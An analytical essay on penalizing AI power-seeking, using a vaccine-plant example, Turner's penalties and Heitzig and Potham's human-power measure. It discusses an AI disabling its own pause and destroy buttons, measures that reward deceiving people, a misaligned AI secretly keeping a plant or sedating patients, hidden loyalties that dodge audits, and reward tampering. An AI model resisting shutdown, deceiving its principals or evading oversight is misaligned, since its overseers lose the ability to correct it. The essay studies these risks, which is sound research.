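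|---|---|---|
| The AI never builds the plant | 10 | 10 |
| The AI keeps the plant | 100 | 100 |
| Handover: the ministry shares the goal fully and ignores requests | 10 | 100 |
| Handover: the ministry obeys every request | 100 | 100 |

Only the like-minded ministry's row changes. The two versions can also be mixed. Turner pointed out to Harris and Suo that, with their way of mixing, POWER is a weighted average of its values in the two pure versions. If the goals vary together with probability $\beta$, the AI's POWER after this handover is 10 + 90 × $\beta$, or 28 when $\beta$ is 0.2.

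In the committee example, Ana got only 3/4 of her randomly drawn wishes with a like-minded Ben because his wishes stayed fixed. If his wishes had changed with hers, she would have got all of them, but her vote would not have been decisive any more often. So when the ministry's goal varies with the AI's, POWER measures how reliably things turn out as the AI would like. When the ministry's goal is fixed, POWER measures what the AI could bring about for a goal that the ministry doesn't share.

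Adding the two parties' POWERs together would be a mistake. With joint variation, the AI and the ministry each have a POWER of 100 after the handover, but both figures come from the same plant, so a penalty on the total would count the plant twice.

Whether to vary the AI's goal alone or both goals together depends on why they match. A health ministry usually wanted fewer deaths long before anyone built the AI. It would still want fewer deaths if the designers had mistakenly given the AI another goal, so the ministry's goal should stay fixed. But if the AI hands the plant to a copy of itself, both would have any mistake from training, so their goals should vary together. The same is true, to some extent, of officials who got their opinions from the AI. An AI trained to adopt the ministry's goals is a mixed case, because its goal follows the ministry's when the ministry changes its mind but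 not when the training goes wrong. A designer who worries about bad training should therefore hold the ministry's goal fixed, even though the two goals normally change together.

### Measuring the principals' own power

Some recent work measures the power of the people around an AI. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an AI whose whole purpose is to increase human power and spread it fairly. They define the power of a person $h$ in a situation $s$ as:

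$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

Here $C_h^{g}(s)$ is the probability that the person would reach goal $g$ if she pursued it, discounted for delay. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1 (the suggested value is 2), which favours reliable options over uncertain ones. Someone who can reach any of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. With $\zeta = 2$, someone who could reach each of four goals half of the time would have $\log_2(4 \times 1/4) = 0$ bits, while someone who could reach either of two goals for certain would have 1 bit.

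This measure distinguishes two ministries that the own-goal penalty treats alike. Suppose the plant has eight possible uses. A ministry that runs it as it sees fit can achieve any one of them, so it has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of power. A ministry that always does what the AI suggests achieves only the AI's choice, whatever its own goal, so it has $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. An AI trying to increase human power would therefore have a reason to prefer an independent recipient. Heitzig and Potham support their proposal with axioms and an analysis of simplified situations, and leave the experiments to a companion paper.

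They vary one person's goal at a time and average everyone else's behaviour over all the goals those people might have, because they think human goals change and nobody can identify them reliably. Someone with like-minded neighbours therefore doesn't score higher because of the agreement. The result is close to the fixed-goal column of the table, since when there are many possible goals, a randomly chosen one rarely matches that person's.

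*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares this measure with two others. *Empowerment* is how much a person's actions can influence what happens next, whether or not the person wants those effects. *Goal revelation* is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If someone rewired the plant's control panel so that each button produced a different product from the one on its label, the minister would never get what he asked for, but an observer who knew the wiring could still work out his wishes from the output. Goal revelation would be as high as with a working panel, but his power in Heitzig and Potham's sense would be zero. An evaluator therefore can't show that a ministry is in charge just by showing that the plant's output changes with the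 minister's wishes. In simulations of random one-step environments, the three measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

People other than the AI's principals can also gain or lose power. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated assistants that help one user while a bystander shares the same grid. Depending on the assistant's objective and capability, the bystander lost power in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated environments. Likewise, a ministry that gained a vaccine plant might hire away a rural hospital's nurses, and a score covering only the AI and the ministry would not include the hospital's loss.

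## Fifth step: deciding whether to penalize an aligned AI

Suppose the designers got the goal right. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call an AI aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. The health ministry and the AI have exactly the same goal, fewer deaths, so $c$ = 1. The ministry ignores the AI's requests, so $o$ = 0. The handover takes both from 10 units of their shared goal to 100. The goal contains no mistake for a penalty to guard against.

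### What a penalty costs the ministry

With the own-goal penalty, the AI either builds the plant as it would have anyway or builds nothing, in which case the ministry loses the 90 units it wanted. The squared version would lead to a loss of 40 units, because the AI would look for a less committed recipient.

The auxiliary-goal penalty is zero for this ministry, because a ministry that ignores requests adds nothing to the AI's abilities. The penalty can still be large for a ministry that trusts its AI. Suppose officials would follow the AI's advice about 60% of the plant. The penalty is then 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, which is more than the reward of 5 for a working plant, so the AI builds nothing. The penalty is the same whether or not the advice would have been good.

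Krakovna remarked that nobody would need an impact measure if the AI's reward were what people really want, and that applies to all of this. A penalty protects the designers from a badly chosen goal but results in lost vaccines, and if the goal is right, that loss brings no benefit.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has gone further, arguing that AI catastrophes would mostly happen because AI systems fail to pursue convergent instrumental goals effectively on people's behalf. An AI that gathers money and equipment for its user makes the user more powerful. If the AI systems that work for people do this badly, and others with goals that nobody wants do it well, people's share of the world's resources will shrink. Suppose a rival organization run by an unaligned AI grows to 100 units of capacity while the ministry stays at 10. The ministry then has 9% of their combined capacity, but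 with the plant it would have had half. A penalty that only careful designers adopt would hold back the systems that people can rely on.

How much weight this argument deserves depends on whether there is a race. If no rival is building anything, the ministry loses 90 units but doesn't fall behind. If a rival is building, the argument seems to me the best reason against penalizing an aligned AI, because the ministry could lose much more than a plant.

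### Principals are not everyone

Krakovna's condition was about what people want, and a ministry includes only some of them. Even an ordinary assistant can serve its user at other people's expense. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, so the rest of the team struggles to meet.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the extreme case, an AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. If it is misaligned, it might take control away from humanity. If it is aligned, the few people it serves could use it to do the same, and it would serve thoughtless or malicious users as faithfully as good ones. They think that plausibly no human can be trusted with so much power. Alignment adds to this danger because people can't carry out a plan using a system that won't follow their instructions. They allow that some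 approaches could reduce the risk of misalignment without adding to the risk of misuse, but argue that many current techniques plausibly do add to it.

Rulers have always depended on people who can refuse to obey them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power, since a dictator whose AI systems ran the key functions of the state would no longer need such people. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and begins to use it for personal ends. Governments have little oversight of systems that companies use only internally, so such a group could act quickly and in secret.

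The AI's real principal may also be hidden. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on AI-enabled coups, which warns of systems that pretend to put the law first while covertly working for a small group. According to the report, the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers built models with a secret loyalty at three scales and audited them with black-box methods, which don't look inside the model. Detection improved when the auditors knew which principal to look for, but remained low. Monitoring the training data reliably found the samples that had planted the loyalty. This helps an outside inspector who can see the data, but not if the project leader who planted the samples controls access to it.

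The vaccine example obscures this problem by referring only to a "ministry." The AI's retained power is 10 whether the ministry is a cabinet that answers to a parliament or one minister with the only set of control codes.

Concentration is therefore a serious worry, but penalizing the AI does little about it. The auxiliary-goal penalty is 0 for giving a plant of any size to a junta that ignores requests. The own-goal penalty would stop that handover, but it would also stop the same handover to an elected government that shares the AI's goal as much as the junta does, because it limits how much the AI builds regardless of who receives it. Concentration also doesn't always end badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that predicting catastrophe from it requires explaining how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The paper adds that spreading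 powerful AI widely isn't automatically safe.

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has published a constitution for it that contains a few hard constraints, such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack, and leaves much of the rest to Claude's judgment. The blog post *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* describes the constitution's rule that Claude should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful demonstrators.

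This rule handles the handover better than either penalty, because it depends on whether the recipient has a rightful claim to the power. It allows the AI to hand the plant to a health ministry but not to a junta, although both would gain the same 90 units. But the AI has to judge legitimacy, and a principal with bad intentions will try to look legitimate. One objection in the blog post is that the company itself is under no equivalent constraint, since the constitution can't govern Anthropic's own decision to build and release Claude. The comparison with soldiers has a weakness too. Soldiers differ, so some may refuse when others obey, but copies of one model are likely to make the same choice.

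### Principals change their minds

An AI's goals can match the ministry's exactly when it builds the plant and differ a year later. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the ministry will decide to make malaria drugs instead of vaccines, while the AI goes on wanting vaccines. If the AI has kept the plant, the ministry gets 100 units of what it wants if it doesn't change its mind and 10 if it does, for an average of 70. If the AI has handed the plant over, the ministry gets 100 either way. The ministry therefore gets 30 fewer units on average when the AI keeps the plant, even though the AI was fully aligned when it made the choice.

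An AI that wanted whatever the ministry currently wants would switch to malaria drugs by itself. It would be as good as a handover if it always understood the ministry's new wishes and acted on them. But the ministry would have to trust that it did, and if the AI made a mistake, the ministry would need the AI's cooperation to correct it.

The important question is therefore who can redirect the plant. The auxiliary-goal penalty addresses this concern well, because the AI can avoid the penalty by handing the plant to an independent ministry, which then gets all of its 90 units. This concern is a good reason to penalize even an aligned AI, but only for the power it retains. The own-goal penalty gives the AI no such incentive to give up control of the plant.

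A score of 0 on the auxiliary goals doesn't show that the ministry can redirect the plant. The AI might install machines that can make only one vaccine. Nobody could then switch the plant to malaria drugs, but the penalty would still be 0 because it measures only the AI's abilities.

### Principals come to depend on the AI

Suppose the ministry owns the plant and makes every decision about it, but only the AI can plan production. Without the AI, the staff can run the plant at 20% of capacity. The ministry has 100 units with the AI running and 10 + 90 × 0.2 = 28 with it switched off. The ministry will therefore hesitate to switch the AI off even if it has a good reason to, such as a suspected fault.

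Dependence can also raise $o$ over time. Officials who have stopped making their own forecasts will tend to follow the AI's, so a ministry that at first shared the AI's goal may end up taking its orders without anyone deciding that it should.

People depend on electricity and dentists without much harm, and a ministry with 100 units that depends on an AI is better off than one with 10 units that doesn't. That is a fair reply as long as the ministry could hire a different AI or train its staff to do the planning within a reasonable time. If it could do neither, the AI is in a stronger position than its lack of keys suggests, and an evaluator should raise the estimate of $o$ to include what the AI could obtain by threatening to stop work. An aligned AI wouldn't make the threat, but the ministry would still lose 72 units if the AI broke down.

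### Rewarding human power instead

None of these worries is about the AI's power for its own sake. In the discussion of Turner's own-goal penalty, Shah similarly said that designers who want to prevent catastrophe would ideally penalize changes in what people can attain. He doubted that restraining the AI instead would protect people, unless the penalty was so strong that the AI did nothing.

Heitzig and Potham measure people's power directly and reward the AI for increasing it. They have published two versions of the measure, and the later one, from their 2026 paper, has five steps.

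The first step is to estimate how well a person $h$ could attain a goal $g$. The value is 1 if the goal already holds in the present situation $s$. Otherwise it is the expected value one step later, reduced by a discount factor:

$$C_h^{g}(s) = \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_h^{g}(s')\right]$$

If a minister is certain to reach a goal in two steps and $\gamma_h$ is 0.9, then $C$ is 0.81. If the process ends before the minister reaches the goal, $C$ is 0. The expectation comes from a model of how people really behave, mistakes included, so options that confuse someone are worth less. For example, an AI that could offer a person any number of options would choose about $(e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ of them, where $\beta_h$ measures how reliably the person picks the option they want. With $\beta_h$ = 2 and $\zeta$ = 2, it would offer about six.

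Next, the AI combines these values into the person's power in bits, $I_h(s)$, which is the logarithmic measure that gave an independent ministry 3 bits and an obedient one 0. The third step combines the power of everybody:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the measure favours people who have little power. Suppose $\xi$ is 1, and a minister and the administrator of a rural hospital each have 1 bit, a choice between two goals. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so $P$ is 0. Now the minister gets a plant and rises to 3 bits, but she hires away the hospital's nurses, which leaves the administrator with no choice (0 bits). The sum is 1/8 + 1 = 1.125, and $P$ falls to −0.17. No gain for the minister could bring $P$ back to 0, because the administrator's term alone is 1.

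This protection has limits. If two officials rise from 1 bit to 3 while the administrator drops from 1 to 0, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.25, so $P$ rises. With $\xi$ = 2, gains by three others who started with 1 bit each couldn't outweigh one person's drop from 1 bit to 0, but gains by a larger group could.

The fourth step adds up the future. It turns the power at each moment $u$ into a shortfall, $D_u = 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}$, which is smaller when people have more power, and then combines the shortfalls:

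$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\left(D_t + \gamma_r D_{t+1} + \gamma_r^2 D_{t+2} + \dots\right)^{\rho}\right]$$

Here $\gamma_r$ is the AI's own discount factor, $\eta$ makes the AI prefer steady power to power that fluctuates, and $\rho$ makes it risk-averse about power. With $\eta$ = 1 and hardly any discounting, two years at $P$ = 1 contribute 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 to the sum, while a year at 0 followed by a year at 2 contributes 1 + 1/4 = 5/4. A lower sum is better, so the AI prefers the two steady years.

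Finally, the AI chooses actions with a higher $L$ more often, but does not always choose the one with the highest. Heitzig and Potham expect any such measure to miss some aspects of power, and an AI that maximized it might push those aspects to bad extremes.

The earlier version is in Heitzig and Potham (2025), *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. It also moves from goals to people to time, but it includes a specific model of how people decide, in which they expect the AI to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. A binding promise therefore increases their power, because they can plan around it, which gives the AI a reason to make promises. The 2026 paper leaves the model of behaviour open and derives most of the formulas from axioms.

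The 2025 paper also reports a small experiment in which an AI shares a gridworld with a simulated person stuck behind a locked door. The AI doesn't know where the person wants to go, and its only reward is the person's power, with every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is a little like a handover, since the AI gives someone else an ability and then steps aside. But the experiment included only one person, so it doesn't show how power should be shared.

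### Keeping and handing over, scored by human power

The table uses the plant with eight possible uses. It takes the ministry as the only person who counts, and ignores delays.

| Situation | What the ministry can bring about | Ministry's power | AI's retained power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI never builds the plant | An empty site | 0 bits | 10 |
| The AI keeps the plant and makes vaccines whatever the ministry says | One use | 0 bits | 100 |
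| The AI keeps the plant and carries out every order, though nothing forces it to | Any of eight uses | 3 bits | 100 |
| Handover: the ministry ignores requests and runs the plant perfectly | Any of eight uses | 3 bits | 10 |
| Handover: the ministry ignores requests and succeeds 80% of the time | Any of eight uses, with probability 0.8 | 2.36 bits | 10 |
| Handover: the ministry follows every suggestion | Only the AI's choice | 0 bits | 100 |

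A faithful AI that keeps the plant gives the ministry as much power as a perfect handover does. If the ministry would run the plant less well than the AI, the measure favours letting the AI keep it. This is reasonable if the ministry can count on the AI, but it leaves the ministry dependent on the AI.

Heitzig and Potham suggest correcting this by making the AI assume that it may break down, or even turn against human power. Suppose a breakdown is permanent and leaves the plant idle. With $\zeta$ = 2, as in the table, and $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ all set to 1, the better option at a single moment is the one with the lower average of $2^{-I}$. Handing over to the 80% ministry gives 0.195. Keeping control gives 0.125 if the AI never fails, but 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.21 if it has a 10% chance of having failed. Handing over becomes better once the failure risk exceeds about 8%.

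The second row may look harsh, since a plant that makes only vaccines is very useful to a ministry that wants vaccines. The measure ignores what people actually want, so it gives the plant no credit. Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the AI forms beliefs about people's real goals and gives more weight to the more likely ones. As the AI became more confident, it would act more like an ordinary assistant, and the ministry would again depend more on the AI having understood its goals correctly.

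The result also depends on how designers list the goals. If they counted vaccines in eight colours of packaging as eight goals, a plant that could make only vaccines would give the ministry 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variants than others and offer a version that treats every possible situation as a goal.

### Side effects that the authors concede

The most troubling concession is that an AI might disable its own pause button. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI that can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. An enabled pause button gives the person one more option, but she loses the AI's help while it is paused. In their approximation, the AI leaves the pause button enabled only if the chance of a pause at each step, multiplied by the power she would lose, is less than about 1. In a simulation where her power was 100 with the AI running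 and 90 without it, the AI allowed pausing if that chance was below about 1/11. If her power without it were only 50, the approximation gives a threshold of about 1/50.

The more people depend on the AI, the less willing it is to let them pause it. It usually disables the destroy button as well, because destruction would make the loss permanent. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. But the AI estimates human power using its own model of the world, and people most need a pause button when that model is wrong. Heitzig and Potham also warn that errors in training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach.

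The AI's caution about irreversible steps is more welcome. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time, the AI in the 2025 paper asks for confirmation twice before it obeys. In the 2026 paper, which weighs delay slightly differently, the AI asks once. A ministry that ordered the AI to scrap the vaccine line would get a chance to reconsider.

The AI may also gain power without aiming to. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, it opens a series of boxes of switches, and each switch controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches, and only the AI can read the rest. It hands over the ones people can read and moves on to the next box, because handing over the others would only cause delay. If each box has ten switches and people can read four of them, then after five boxes people have 20 switches and the AI has 30. An AI that gave the ministry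 a simple control panel and kept the technical interface to itself would gain power in much the same way. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem, because human power rises too. It is a problem for a ministry that may change its mind, because the AI could use the controls it kept for any goal.

The measure can reward deception. Suppose two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each achieves her goal with probability 3/4. If only one does, she succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each succeeds with probability 1/6. With accurate beliefs, they settle on one cooperating and the other not. If the AI convinces each that the other won't cooperate, both will, since 1/3 is better than 1/6, and each then succeeds with probability 3/4. The measure scores this outcome higher, so the AI has a reason to mislead them.

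Even the preference for equality can fail. Suppose an AI is dividing a budget between two regional ministries, and a share $m$ gives a ministry $m^2$ bits, perhaps because half a plant is much less than half as useful as a whole one. An equal split gives each ministry a quarter of a bit, and the sum of $2^{-I}$ is 1.68. If one ministry gets everything, they have 1 bit and 0 bits, and the sum is 1.5. The AI prefers the lower sum, so it gives one ministry the whole budget. If the bits grew in proportion to the money, it would split the budget equally.

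Some of these problems would be milder if human power were only a limit on what the AI may do. The 2026 paper proposes a version in which the AI helps its current principal with whatever the principal wants, but may take an action only if:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-2^{-L(s')}\right] \;\ge\; \frac{-2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}$$

The right-hand side is the value of a future in which human power stays at its present level forever. The AI could build the plant for the ministry only if doing so didn't leave people as a whole with less power over the long run. Heitzig and Potham note that limits like this can be impossible to satisfy. If an epidemic were already reducing everyone's power, even the best available plan might break the rule, and designers would have to decide in advance what the AI should do in that case.

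### Which quantity to limit

An AI that follows this rule could still collect switches that only it can read, which an auxiliary-goal penalty would discourage. The rule and the penalty work fairly well together, because the rule protects what people can do and the penalty limits what the AI could do for a goal they don't share. The table lists the relevant quantity for each worry and its size in the vaccine example.

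| Worry about an aligned AI | Quantity worth limiting | In the vaccine example |
|---|---|---|
| The principals change their minds | The AI's gain in retained power | 90 if it keeps the plant, 90 × $o$ after a handover |
| The principals use the capacity at other people's expense | The power that other people lose | The hospital administrator's fall from 1 bit to 0 |
| One person controls everything, openly or in secret | The share of the capacity that any one person can redirect alone | The whole plant, if one minister has the only control codes |
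| The principals can't manage without the AI | The gap between their power with the AI running and with it switched off | 72 units, if the staff can run only 20% of the plant |
| The AI's goal advances because the principals share it | None | The 90 units that the ministry wanted |

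## Sixth step: applying the result to an AI that may be misaligned

The *written goal* is the one the designers specified, which for the vaccine plant is fewer deaths. The *learned goal* is the one the trained AI actually pursues. The two are the same in an aligned AI, but if the AI is misaligned, the own-goal penalty depends on which one the designers put into the formula.

### How the two goals come apart

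Designers often train an AI by *reinforcement learning*. Each attempt gets a numerical reward, and training changes the AI to make whatever led to high rewards more likely. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that the AI need not come to want high rewards, or whatever the designers meant to reward. He imagined a person pressing a button to reward an AI each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the thinking that led to the behaviour. That thinking was mostly about rubbish and bins, so the AI has no particular reason to start caring about the button.

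Different kinds of thinking can lead to the same behaviour. If an AI earns a reward only for reaching a target, and the target is the only red object around, training favours heading for red objects as strongly as heading for targets. Suppose the health ministry's AI trained in simulated hospitals and earned a reward whenever deaths fell. In the simulations, wards with fewer dying patients were also quieter. The AI may have learned to prevent deaths or to make wards quiet, and its behaviour in training would look the same either way. The two goals would lead to different behaviour once the AI had a plant that could make sedatives as well as vaccines, because an AI that had learned to make wards quiet could then sedate patients who didn't need it.

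Some people think Turner went too far. The question post *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the real target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning methods. Turner has also changed part of his view. In 2022 he thought an AI would not know about reward early in training and so could hardly start seeking it. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and in a later review of the essay he dropped the argument and said he now finds reward-seeking more likely. He still holds that reward is not by definition an AI's goal. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence about tampering, but Turner adds that there is no experimental data on whether models choose ordinary actions for the sake of reward.

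It matters little who is right in the vaccine plant case, because an AI that wanted reward for its own sake would also have a learned goal other than fewer deaths.

An AI may not have a single learned goal. Thorstad distinguishes the function designers reward from any function the system optimizes internally, and notes that some researchers doubt AI systems will have an internal one. He adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his own, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and the law. An AI that wants quiet wards might likewise care about patients to some extent. The calculations below assume one learned goal because attainable utility is defined for one goal at a time.

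The written goal can be wrong too. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. The earlier scoring on auxiliary goals has this flaw. It gives a reward of 5 for a working plant, so it would still reward the AI for building the plant after a trial had shown that mosquito nets save more lives.

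### Three handovers that look alike

In each of the three handovers below, the ministry ignores the AI's requests, so $o = 0$. In the first, an aligned AI gives the plant to a ministry that makes vaccines. In the second, a misaligned AI, which wants quiet wards, gives the plant to the same ministry. In the third, the misaligned AI gives it to a ministry that makes sedatives, because its officials are tired of complaints from hospitals and want quiet wards as much as the AI does.

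| Situation | Auxiliary-goal penalty | Own-goal penalty on the written goal | Own-goal penalty on the learned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI, ministry makes vaccines | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Misaligned AI, ministry makes vaccines | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Misaligned AI, ministry makes sedatives | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Either AI keeps the plant | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The own-goal figures use equation 2 with a weight of 1. The auxiliary goals are again repairing roads and printing schoolbooks. Neither ministry does this work, so after each handover the AI's attainable utility on these goals stays at 10 and the penalty is 0.

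The aligned AI's written and learned goals are both fewer deaths. When it hands over the plant, the vaccines raise its attainable utility for that goal from 10 to 100. Dividing the increase of 90 by the base of 10 gives a score of 9 for both goals.

The misaligned AI scores the same 9 on the written goal when the ministry makes vaccines, although it doesn't care about deaths. If it did pursue the written goal, it could achieve 100 units by leaving the ministry alone. The vaccines do nothing for quiet wards, so the AI scores 0 on its learned goal.

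With the sedative ministry, the scores are reversed. The plant prevents no deaths and fully serves the AI's learned goal. If the AI keeps the plant, it could use it for any goal, so the score is 9 on every measure.

Only the sedative handover harms anyone, but no column penalizes it alone. The written-goal penalty even ranks the handovers backwards, giving 9 to the two that save lives and 0 to the harmful one. Accounting for deaths from the sedatives hardly helps. If those deaths lowered the AI's attainable utility on the written goal from 10 to 4, equation 2 would count the loss and give 0.6, a fifteenth of the penalty for making vaccines, while equation 5 would still give 0 because it counts only gains. The learned-goal penalty does penalize the sedative handover, but it gives the aligned AI's handover the same score.

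### What designers can compute

When Turner proposed the own-goal penalty, he reasoned that designers only have to stop the AI from becoming much more able to achieve its primary goal, and added, "But we know the primary goal!" Designers do know the goal they wrote down, but they may not know the goal a trained system has learned. Turner's own copy of the post now opens with his warning that rewards don't specify goals.

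Watching the AI won't reliably show its learned goal. Turner's review notes that different motives can produce identical behaviour, and that even a model's written reasoning is ambiguous. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or copying how AI systems talk in the text it learned from. It may also want the reward as a means to something else. So designers can estimate the first two columns of the table if they have a model of how the ministry behaves, but only someone who invents the example can fill in the last column.

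They could still guess, and add quiet wards to a list of nine unrelated auxiliary goals. The sedative handover would then score 90/100 = 0.9 and both vaccine handovers would score 0. This works only if somebody has already thought of quiet wards. And if the designers suspect that a ministry might drug its patients, they could ask it what it plans to make, or send inspectors, without any theory of what the AI wants.

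Turner's warning also applies to the penalty. Subtracting it during training doesn't necessarily make the AI want to stay weak. Training strengthens whatever habits kept the penalty low, such as handing back keys in the simulated hospitals, and the AI may not keep those habits in a real plant.

One way around this is to use the score outside the AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes *motivation control*, which shapes what an AI wants, from *option control*, which shapes what it can do. A penalty in the reward is an attempt at motivation control. A separate program that calculated the auxiliary-goal score and blocked every action above 5 would be option control, and it would work whatever the AI had learned, provided the AI couldn't fool it. In the table, it would stop either AI from keeping the plant and allow all three handovers. Carlsmith thinks alignment work has concentrated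 too much on the extremes of trusting an AI with any option or assuming the worst about its motives. Societies use both kinds of control against crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

### Shah's question

No version of the power penalty applies to what people can attain, although Shah thought that a penalty meant to prevent catastrophe ideally should. The own-goal penalty restrains only the AI's pursuit of its own goal, which differs from people's goals. Shah asked why that restraint should leave people able to pursue theirs.

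He considered the possible answer that the AI's power explains both. On this view, penalizing the AI for gains on its own goal keeps its power low, and if its power stays low, everyone else can pursue their goals about as well as they could without the AI. Shah doubted that a moderate penalty would keep its power low. Turner's answer is the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that an AI with no incentive to gain power has little reason to cause a catastrophe.

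The sedative ministry is a problem for the link between low power and safety. After the handover, the AI can still achieve 10 units of any goal by its own acts or requests, but a great many patients can no longer spend their days as they choose. A defender of the conjecture could say that the AI did seek power in a broader sense, because it chose this ministry to get quiet wards. That seems right to me, but this broader sense is effective power, measured on the learned goal. So the conjecture holds here only if it is about effective power, the one column that designers can't calculate.

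Krakovna's example of a virus that escapes from a laboratory by accident doesn't need a misaligned AI, and a similar accident could happen here. A vaccine plant may have to store live virus, and some could get out and start a pandemic. Nobody would gain power, so a penalty on gains alone would be 0, whether it used auxiliary goals or the AI's own. The ordinary auxiliary-goal penalty also counts losses, but only the AI's own. Suppose the AI runs in a distant data centre, and the pandemic closes suppliers, which makes roads a little harder to repair and lowers the AI's attainable utility from 10 to 9. The penalty would be 0.1, compared with 9 for keeping the plant. If the AI thought a leak had a 1% chance, the penalty for the risk would be 0.001.

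Raising the weight enough for 0.001 to matter would rule out almost every useful action. A measure of people's own power, such as Heitzig and Potham's, would reflect the pandemic much better because it adds up the power the victims lose. The ordinary remedy is containment rules for the plant, and the ministry needs those rules even if the builder's goals are perfect.

### When the ministry has its own reasons

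A ministry that fully shares a harmful learned goal is an extreme case. More often, the principals want some of the same things as the AI for other reasons. Hospitals need sedatives for operations, so a sensible ministry might use 70% of the plant for vaccines and 30% for sedatives. The sedatives also serve the misaligned AI's goal, because patients under anaesthetic are quiet.

The AI's attainable utility on the learned goal is now 10 + 27 = 37, and the penalty on that goal is 2.7. On the written goal, its attainable utility is 10 + 63 = 73 and the penalty is 6.3. The auxiliary-goal penalty is still 0. The 2.7 correctly measures what the AI gains, but it does not measure harm, since surgeons need those sedatives.

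This ministry and one that wants quiet wards would use a larger plant differently. This ministry buys sedatives for surgeons and stops when they have enough, so if the plant were ten times as large, its sedatives would still be worth about 27 units to the AI. A ministry that shared the AI's learned goal would bring it 900 units. An evaluator who doesn't know the learned goal can still ask which uses of the plant would keep growing if the ministry had more capacity, and whether anyone should want that much of them.

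Overlap also affects whether the AI will try to keep the plant. In Carlsmith's account, going rogue is rational for an AI only if it is better than the AI's best alternative, given the chance of failure, how much the AI minds failing, and how much it dislikes what it would have to do in the process. His example is an employee who could hack the payment system for $10 million and live on the run. Whether she does it depends partly on how much she likes her job.

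Suppose an AI that tries to secretly keep the plant gets 100 units of its learned goal if it succeeds and 0 if the ministry finds out and shuts it down. If the AI has no scruples, its choice depends only on its chance of success.

| What the ministry makes | What the misaligned AI gets from an honest handover | Chance of success above which keeping the plant pays |
|---|---|---|
| Only vaccines | 10 | 10% |
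| Vaccines, and sedatives for surgeons | 37 | 37% |
| Only sedatives, for quiet wards | 100 | Never |

An AI whose principals partly serve its learned goal is therefore less tempted to break the rules. Designers could use this benefit by giving an AI legitimate ways to get some of what it wants. But the AI in the last row behaves best of all. It will hand over the plant on time, keep no spare key and pass every test for power-seeking, because its principals do what it wants. An honest handover is good evidence that the AI doesn't need to keep the plant, but much weaker evidence that it wants what the designers wanted.

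### AI systems that help to build their successors

Some AI systems already build capacity their principals will own, in the form of the next AI model. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between mid-August and late October studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. It also found that human researchers remain in control and mainly use the models as assistants,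 though it saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

The figure of 1.9 is less solid than the interval suggests. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't properly check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up is tentative too, because much of the redacted evidence is ambiguous.

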